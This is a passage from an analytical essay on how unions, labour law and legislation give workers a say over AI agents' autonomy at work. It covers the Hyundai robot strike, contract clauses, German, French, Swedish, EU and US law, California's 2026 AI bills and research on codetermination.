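The largest recent fight for a veto was in South Korea. Hyundai Motor plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, in its car plants, starting in the US state of Georgia. In January 2026, Hyundai's Korean union warned that "not a single robot" could enter a workplace without an agreement between union and management, The Korea Times reported in *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026).

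In July the union began a partial strike, its first over humanoid robots according to *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026). In August it added its first full-day strike in ten years. Hyundai lost about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales to the stoppages, according to industry sources in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). Another Korea Times report from the same day, *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026), puts the lost sales at more than 1 trillion won.

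Hyundai agreed to share information about new projects and how it carries them out, but it didn't give the union the veto it wanted. The two sides agreed to "jointly respond to future changes in the industry" and declared that robots and AI were essential to the company's survival. About 62% of those who voted accepted the deal (Choi, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*).

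The promise of a joint response could develop into a stronger commitment or lead only to an annual meeting. Pay was also part of the dispute, so members may have accepted a weak promise on robots in return for money, much as the West Coast longshoremen did in 1960. Still, this union had nearly 40,000 members and could halt production at one of the world's largest carmakers. If it couldn't win a veto over new machines, the staff of an insurance office are unlikely to win one over an AI agent by striking.

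### What each group of workers got

| Form of influence | Who has it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Hyundai's union | New projects and technology |
| | Many McClatchy unions | New technology, usually 30 days ahead |
| Consultation | Kaiser's unions | AI projects across regions, and ideas from teams |
| | Screenwriters, from 2026 | Licensing scripts to train AI |
| Bargaining before a change | Politico journalists | New AI tools that materially affect jobs |
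| | Aramark staff | New technology, in local talks |
| Joint decision, fixed in the contract | Politico and Ziff Davis journalists | Human oversight or review of AI's work |
| Collective veto | None of these groups, though Hyundai's and EdSource's unions demanded one | |
| Individual choice | Screenwriters | Whether to use AI in their own writing |
| | Some McClatchy reporters | Whether their name appears |

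The Politico journalists' contract requires the company to bargain before it introduces an AI tool, but not to reach agreement. It also sets a standard for human oversight that applies in the meantime. Neither side can change such a standard alone until the contract ends, so it works as a joint decision made in advance.

When an employer raises the autonomy of an agent it already has, the standard for AI output matters more than the duty to bargain. Politico's duty to bargain applies to *new* tools. Suppose the insurer has the same clause and moves its agent from asking before each refusal (L4) to sending refusals without asking (L5). The insurer could argue that this is an old tool with a different setting. The union might persuade an arbitrator otherwise, since the change would transform the handlers' jobs, but if the case took as long as Politico's, the ruling would come more than a year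 later. A clause like the one at Ziff Davis avoids this dispute because it covers whatever the AI produces, whether the tool is old or new.

Neither clause guarantees a good review. An editor who approves fifty AI summaries an hour still meets a requirement that only says to review them. The East Coast dockworkers dealt with a similar problem by negotiating how many people work with each crane. An insurance union could negotiate a daily limit on how many refusals each handler reviews. The insurer would then choose between paying for more handlers and letting the agent refuse fewer claims.

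## Legal rights over workplace technology and their measured effects

A law can give workers a say over an AI agent even if they have no union contract. But the main labour laws of Germany, France, Sweden and the United States don't mention an agent's autonomy level, so workers have to influence it through their rights over other matters, such as monitoring or working conditions.

### Germany: consent to software that can monitor staff

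German employers need the works council's consent for a lot of workplace software. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of codetermination over the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads "designed to" broadly, so the rule covers any software that can monitor staff, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides, and its decision takes the place of an agreement.

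The council's right would almost certainly cover the insurance office's agent if the agent records which handler approved each refusal and how long she took. The insurer then couldn't introduce the agent without the council's consent, which the council could withhold until the insurer agreed to cap the agent's autonomy. But because the right concerns monitoring, a conciliation committee would have a firm basis for limiting how managers use the approval times and a much weaker one for requiring a handler to approve refusals at all.

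The right may even be weakest where the agent has the most autonomy. Each handler's approvals generate data all day at L4, but she approves nothing at L5, so the insurer could argue that moving from L4 to L5 reduces monitoring and needs no new consent. A council that wants a say over later increases in autonomy should therefore secure it in the first agreement, while the insurer still needs the council's signature.

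Two other sections have mentioned AI by name since 2021. Under section 90, the employer must tell the council in good time about planned work processes, including the use of AI, and consult it early enough for its suggestions to affect the plan. This is only a right to consultation, but it fits an agent's autonomy level better than section 87 does because it doesn't depend on monitoring. Section 80(3) lets the council bring in an expert. The council normally has to show that it needs one, but the law presumes the need when it has to assess AI. The council and the employer must still agree on the expert and the cost. If Aghion and Tirole are right about real authority, this help may be worth more to the council than another formal right.

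Sections 111 and 112 may help the payment clerk more. If fundamentally new working methods could seriously disadvantage a substantial part of the workforce, the council can demand a *social plan*, which compensates those who lose out, and the conciliation committee can impose one. The council can't use this right to stop the change, and a change that hurts only a few clerks may not trigger it.

The first German ruling on generative AI at work went against the works council. According to Littler's *Germany*, the employer published guidelines for using ChatGPT and let staff use it through a web browser if they opened private accounts at their own expense. The group works council asked the Hamburg labour court to make the employer block ChatGPT, and the court refused in January 2024. It saw no risk of surveillance because staff used the tool voluntarily and only in the browser, according to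 Bird & Bird's *Erstes Urteil zu Rechten des Betriebsrats bei Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz*. The council's claims under two other parts of section 87, on staff conduct and health, also failed, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council*.

The ruling covers only employers that neither supply AI nor require anyone to use it (Loschelder, *Keine Mitbestimmung bei Guidelines für den Einsatz von ChatGPT*, 2024). An insurer that buys a claims agent and routes every burst-pipe claim through it does both. In theory, it could avoid involving the works council by asking claims handlers to bring their own agents, but no sensible insurer would put customers' files into its employees' private accounts.

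### France: consultation before the software goes live

French workers have a weaker right, which some courts have enforced quite strictly. Article L.2312-8 of the labour code requires larger employers to inform and consult the *comité social et économique* (CSE), the elected staff committee, about new technologies and any important change to working conditions. The employer must wait for the committee's opinion before going ahead but does not have to follow it.

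CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA* describes a company that told its CSE in January 2024 that it planned to introduce several applications that used AI. The committee repeatedly asked to be consulted, and the company answered that it only had to inform the committee. The committee sued in June, and the company opened a consultation in September. In November the committee went back to court because staff were already using the tools. The company said it was only testing the tools.

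The court in Nanterre ruled for the committee in February 2025 and suspended the tools until the consultation was over. It held that the pilot had gone beyond the testing needed to present a finished plan and amounted to a first rollout. This closes a loophole for agents, since an insurer could otherwise run one at L5 for a year and call it a pilot. But the committee waited 13 months for its ruling, compared with 15 months for the journalists at Politico.

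Other committees have since won similar cases. In July 2025, a court in Créteil suspended a press group's generative AI tools, according to CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*. Management at the group, Infopro Digital, had argued that generative AI wasn't a new technology and wouldn't affect how people worked. The court ordered the company to switch off the tools it had given employees until it finished consulting them, or pay €1,000 for each day it didn't comply, according to the journalists' union SNJ.

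Courts don't order a consultation for every piece of AI software. In February 2026 a Paris court found that a company didn't have to consult its works council (CSE) about Copilot 365, Microsoft's office assistant, according to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*. Two weeks earlier, a Nanterre court had ruled that consultation was required for different software. CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA* concludes from the Nanterre ruling that a tool's effects matter more than its technology.

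That approach would suit autonomy levels well. An assistant that drafts a handler's emails changes her job a little, but an agent that starts refusing claims without her changes it a lot, even if the software is two years old. The duty to bargain in Politico's contract covers only new AI tools, whereas the French code also covers important changes to working conditions, so an increase from L4 to L5 might well require its own consultation. The consultation would give the staff time, normally one month, or two with an expert, after which the insurer could do what it planned.

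### Sweden: negotiate first, then decide

Sweden's Co-determination in the Workplace Act, which took effect in 1977, gives unions a right to negotiate but leaves the final decision to the employer. Section 11 requires an employer to start negotiations with the union with which it has a collective agreement before deciding on an important change to its operations or to its employees' working conditions. Under section 12, the union can also demand negotiations about smaller matters. If local talks fail, the union can take the dispute to national level. The employer normally has to wait until the negotiations end before it decides.

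So a Swedish union, like a French committee, can't block a higher autonomy level. Unlike the committee, though, the union negotiates instead of giving an opinion, and since most Swedish employees work under collective agreements, it can trade a concession on the agent for something in another negotiation. The act also lets a union veto some contracts with outside suppliers if they would break the law or a collective agreement. Parliament wrote that part with contractors in mind, and it probably wouldn't cover an agent that an insurer runs itself.

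### The EU AI Act: information and oversight, but later

The European Union's AI Act applies in all three countries. Its strictest rules cover *high-risk* uses, and Annex III lists the main ones. Several are in employment, including hiring, dismissal, monitoring workers' performance, and allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits.

For these uses, Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The employer must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The employer doesn't have to consult them, but the act lets member states give workers stronger rights.

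Employers now have more time to comply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for the uses in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay includes AI used in employment.

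Even in 2028 the act may not help most of the people in the insurance office. Annex III covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, but not the settling of household claims. Using an agent to refuse a claim for a burst pipe is therefore not high-risk in itself, and it gives the call-centre worker no rights under the act. The loss adjusters might have rights if the agent gives difficult inspections to those who complain least, but probably not if it assigns them by postcode. The handlers would be covered if the agent also scored their work, though that right again depends on monitoring and not on how much the agent is allowed to do.

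### What American employers must bargain over

American workers have no works councils, so their legal rights over an agent depend mostly on having a union, and only about 6% of private-sector employees have one. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 limits how employers can consult non-union workers, because it forbids employers to dominate or support a labour organisation. Congress meant to stop sham unions, but the ban can also cover a staff committee that management sets up to discuss working conditions. An insurer without a union can ask its handlers what they think of L5, but it may be breaking the law if it creates a staff committee and starts making deals with it.

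Where there is a union, the employer's duty to bargain depends on the subject. The act requires employers to bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which are called *mandatory* subjects. The employer can't change them until it has bargained in good faith and the two sides have either agreed or reached an impasse. Most other matters are *permissive*, meaning the two sides may discuss them, but the employer can refuse and act on its own.

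Nobody can say for certain on which side an agent's autonomy level falls, because the two leading Supreme Court cases point in different directions.

In *Fibreboard v. NLRB* (1964), a manufacturer had replaced its maintenance staff with a contractor's employees, who did the same work at the same plant. The Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained with the union first, because it had not invested new capital or changed the basic operation of the business, only found cheaper workers. A union could make the same argument against an insurer that lets an AI agent take over refusing claims, since the claims, policies and letters would stay the same and only the person handling them would be replaced.

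The insurer would quote Justice Stewart, who agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit the ruling. He thought employers had no duty to bargain over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as investing in labour-saving machinery.

*First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981) moved the law closer to Stewart's view. The company cleaned a nursing home, but cancelled the contract after a dispute over fees and dismissed the cleaners. The court held that the company didn't have to bargain over the decision to close part of its business. For decisions of this kind, bargaining is mandatory only if its benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. The company still had to bargain over the effects of the decision, such as severance pay.

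The union in the insurance office has a decent argument under this test, because bargaining can easily change a setting but could hardly have saved a contract the company no longer wanted. The insurer would answer that it can't negotiate over every software update. If the insurer won, the union could still bargain over the setting's effects, which would help the payment clerk more than the handler.

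The union would not have a veto either way. On a mandatory subject, the employer can still impose its last offer once talks reach an impasse, but it must first explain itself and wait, much like a Swedish employer.

### Bills in 2026: limits on AI passed, rights for unions did not

The dispute over decisions and effects also came up in Washington State, where House Bill 1622 would have made public employers bargain over the decision to use AI. The Association of Washington Cities objected in *Action needed* (2026) that the bill would significantly change management rights, and that employers already had to bargain over the impacts on wages, hours and working conditions. April Sims, who leads the state's union federation, said that bargaining over impacts happens only after the technology is in place, according to Route Fifty's *Washington lawmakers to consider requiring union talks over government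 use of AI* (2025). She is surely right that the timing matters for a large system, since few cities will return software they have paid for. The Association of Washington Cities (2026) reported that the bill didn't pass in 2026.

California's unions did much better. They asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign nine bills on AI and got seven, according to Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists the new laws, and Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, describes two of the bills that Newsom vetoed. These are the ones that come closest to an agent's autonomy level, along with others he signed that month:

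| Bill | Content | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 | Licensed health professionals, not AI, make clinical decisions | Signed |
| SB 947 | No dismissal or discipline by AI without human oversight and corroborating data | Signed |
| SB 928 | California State University can't replace its faculty with AI | Signed |
| AB 2148 | Public school employees and contractors must be people | Signed |
| AB 2575 | Protection for health workers who override clinical AI | Vetoed |
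| Bill on public employers | 45 days' notice to unions before buying or introducing AI that affects their workers | Vetoed |

The four signed bills limit what AI may do. The two vetoed bills would have given workers or their unions the freedom to overrule the software and time to respond before it was introduced. In effect, California has set a few legal limits on AI autonomy and left employers to decide how much to allow within those limits. Newsom may have had other reasons for each veto, so I wouldn't infer a theory of labour law from the pattern.

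AB 1979 comes closest to a statutory cap on an agent's autonomy. Besides protecting professionals' judgement, the July version prohibited clinics from using AI by itself to perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). It still allowed automated reminders and notices of updated records, so an agent could send an appointment reminder at L5 but not decide by itself what treatment a patient needs. This is much more definite than Kaiser Permanente's promise of human evaluation "as appropriate". The Medical Board listed Kaiser among the opponents who wanted amendments. The cap covers only work that requires a licence, so it would not apply to the work of claims handlers or the unlicensed staff Kaiser's unions worried about.

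AB 2575 would have eased the pressure on workers to agree with clinical AI systems. In the version that the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) analysed in May, an employer couldn't punish a worker merely for overriding such a system or relying on it. Covering both was sensible, since a nurse who can be disciplined for either has no safe choice. A similar rule might have helped the recruiting director who had to defend every disagreement with his software.

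Before SB 947 became law, lawmakers removed an appeals process for workers, their right to sue employers to force compliance, and coverage of contractors, according to *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), an early version of Johnson's article published by Lost Coast Outpost. The law still requires human oversight, but the cuts leave workers with fewer ways to find out whether it happens.

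### Proposals for federal law

States can do little about bargaining in private firms, because federal law governs it and courts tend to strike down state rules that interfere. Bloomberg Law's *New Washington Law Gives State Labor Board Powers If NLRB Fails* (2026) reports that courts have temporarily blocked laws in California and New York that would let state boards step in when the federal labour board doesn't act. This helps explain why the Washington bill and the Californian notice bill covered only public employers. For workers at private firms, such as a claims handler at an insurer, Congress would have to change the law.

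On 30 November 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, published a brief by Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs, and that they need unions to use this knowledge to protect themselves. It recommends that lawmakers strengthen collective bargaining through bills like the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union, penalise employers who break the law, and let arbitrators settle a first contract if talks fail.

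The PRO Act would help the handlers form a union and then get a contract. It wouldn't by itself settle whether the contract has to deal with the agent's autonomy, because Fibreboard and First National Maintenance would still govern that. The institute's earlier *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* addresses this more directly with a smaller proposal. It suggests that Congress clarify workers' right to bargain about AI, and that employers disclose their monitoring and automated decision systems in a form workers can use. If Congress made an increase in an agent's autonomy a mandatory subject of bargaining, a union could demand talks before the insurer changed the setting. The list of AI tools that Kaiser's unions asked for would also be much harder to refuse.

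*Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, a Roosevelt Institute brief by Patrick Oakford from the same month, proposes that Congress let states set up bargaining over AI that covers many employers at once. If every insurer in the state had the same cap, none would lose business to the others because of it. Customers might be worse off, though, because no insurer could then attract them by settling claims faster.

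None of this looks likely to pass soon. In a spring letter, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the institute and its allies complained that the Senate hadn't even considered a comprehensive AI bill.

### Does representation change anything?

No study has yet measured what happens when workers decide how much autonomy an AI agent has. Economists have measured the effects of worker representation in general, such as works councils or seats on a company's board. Their results are useful mainly for checking the large claims on both sides, that giving workers power ruins firms or that it transforms work.

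These effects are hard to measure because firms with worker representation also differ from other firms in other ways. In *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (2020), Blandhol, Mogstad, Nilsson and Vestad found that Norwegian workers had higher and more secure incomes in firms with worker directors, but those firms were also larger and more unionised. After the researchers accounted for firm size and unionisation, worker directors made little or no difference to either.

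Jäger, Schoefer and Heining used a cleaner comparison in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). German stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees used to have to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. A reform in August 1994 ended this duty for new corporations but kept it for existing ones. Two otherwise similar firms founded a few months apart could therefore have different boards for decades. Comparing firms founded before and after the reform comes close to an experiment, and as a check the researchers also looked at another type of company that the reform didn't affect.

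Workers' board seats had no measurable effect on wages or on the share of income that went to workers, and they didn't clearly reduce profits. Firms with worker directors outsourced less and invested more in buildings and machines. The higher investment counts against the prediction that owners will take their capital elsewhere as soon as workers get a say. The unchanged income share doesn't quite fit Freeman and Lazear's assumption that more power always wins workers a larger share.

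In 1991, Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. *Voice at Work*, by Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, compared how firms above and below that size changed. Workers with the new right didn't become less likely to quit, and the quality of their jobs improved slightly at most. Their firms became slightly more productive and more likely to survive. Interviewees said representation had mostly helped information circulate, without giving workers much power.

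Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed the wider evidence in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and concluded that codetermination has either no effect or small positive effects on workers and firms. They also examined national reforms from the 1960s to the 2010s and found no effect on the economy as a whole or on relations between workers and employers. One of their explanations is that codetermination laws usually give workers little authority, such as a third of a board's seats, which isn't enough to win a vote. Another is that the countries with these laws already had a good deal of informal consultation.

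For AI agents, these studies are reassuring about modest rights but offer almost no evidence about strong ones. If an insurer lets worker representatives discuss the autonomy level and outvotes them when it disagrees, the arrangement probably won't hurt the firm, and the handlers may not notice much difference. A right to block L5 is narrower than a board seat but gives workers more power over the decision it covers, and the studies include nothing quite like it.

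### Works councils and new machines

Studies of technology are more directly relevant, but they mostly report correlations. *Robots and Worker Voice* (2020), by Belloc, Burdin and Landini, used a survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries and found that those with employee representation were more likely to use robots and data-analysis software than similar ones without it. So representatives don't generally block these technologies. They might make them easier to introduce, for instance by organising training, or workplaces that invest heavily might be more likely to have representatives.

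The evidence from Germany is more mixed. Using a 2016 survey, Genz, Bellmann and Matthes found in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (2019) that workplaces with a works council had less digital technology on average, but the relationship reversed where many employees did physically demanding work. Councils may well welcome machines that reduce physical strain and resist those that threaten office jobs. If so, one would expect resistance in an insurance office.

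Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker followed individual German workers over time in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* When a plant introduced robots, its existing employees were more likely to keep their jobs if it had a works council, and older workers benefited most. Plants with councils also gave more training and bought better robots, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. Tracking the same people is better than a single survey, but councils were not assigned to plants at random, so plants with councils may have had better managers to begin with.

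The study also provides little evidence about the next generation of workers, because a plant's records don't show a loss when young applicants aren't hired.

*Technological Change at Work* (2011), Adam Seth Litwin's study of how Kaiser Permanente introduced electronic health records, found that the new system improved performance more in clinics where employees were more involved in decisions about their work. This supports the argument from knowledge. The clinics belonged to one organisation and used the same software, so they differed in fewer ways than separate firms would, though good managers could still have produced both the involvement and the results. Kaiser's workers were also protected from layoffs, and the same involvement might produce less in an office without that protection.

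### Consultation over AI itself

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in finance and manufacturing across seven countries about AI (Lane, Williams and Broecke, *The Impact of AI on the Workplace*, 2023). Workers tended to report better effects from AI on their performance and working conditions where the employer consulted workers or their representatives about new technology.

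Consultation itself may help, or considerate employers may both consult their staff and treat them well in other ways. If the second explanation is right, a law forcing other employers to consult would achieve much less. The survey dates from early 2022, before ChatGPT, and the AI that respondents had in mind rarely acted on its own.

More recent work looks at particular workplaces and contracts. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* draws on case studies from Germany and the United States and argues that public policy affects how much say workers get over new technology, which is consistent with the legal differences between the two countries. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) surveys unionised workers about their experience of contract clauses on these subjects. Neither method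 can show how the same workplaces would have fared without the law or the clause.

An insurer with forty offices could learn much more about autonomy levels than any of these studies shows. It could let elected staff and managers jointly set the agent's level in twenty offices chosen at random, and let managers alone set it in the rest. After a year, independent assessors who didn't know which office a claim came from could recheck a sample of refused claims. The insurer would also compare how long customers waited, how many staff left, and what happened to the payment clerks. Half the offices might well end up at the same level whoever chose it, which would be useful to know before any strike over the right to decide.
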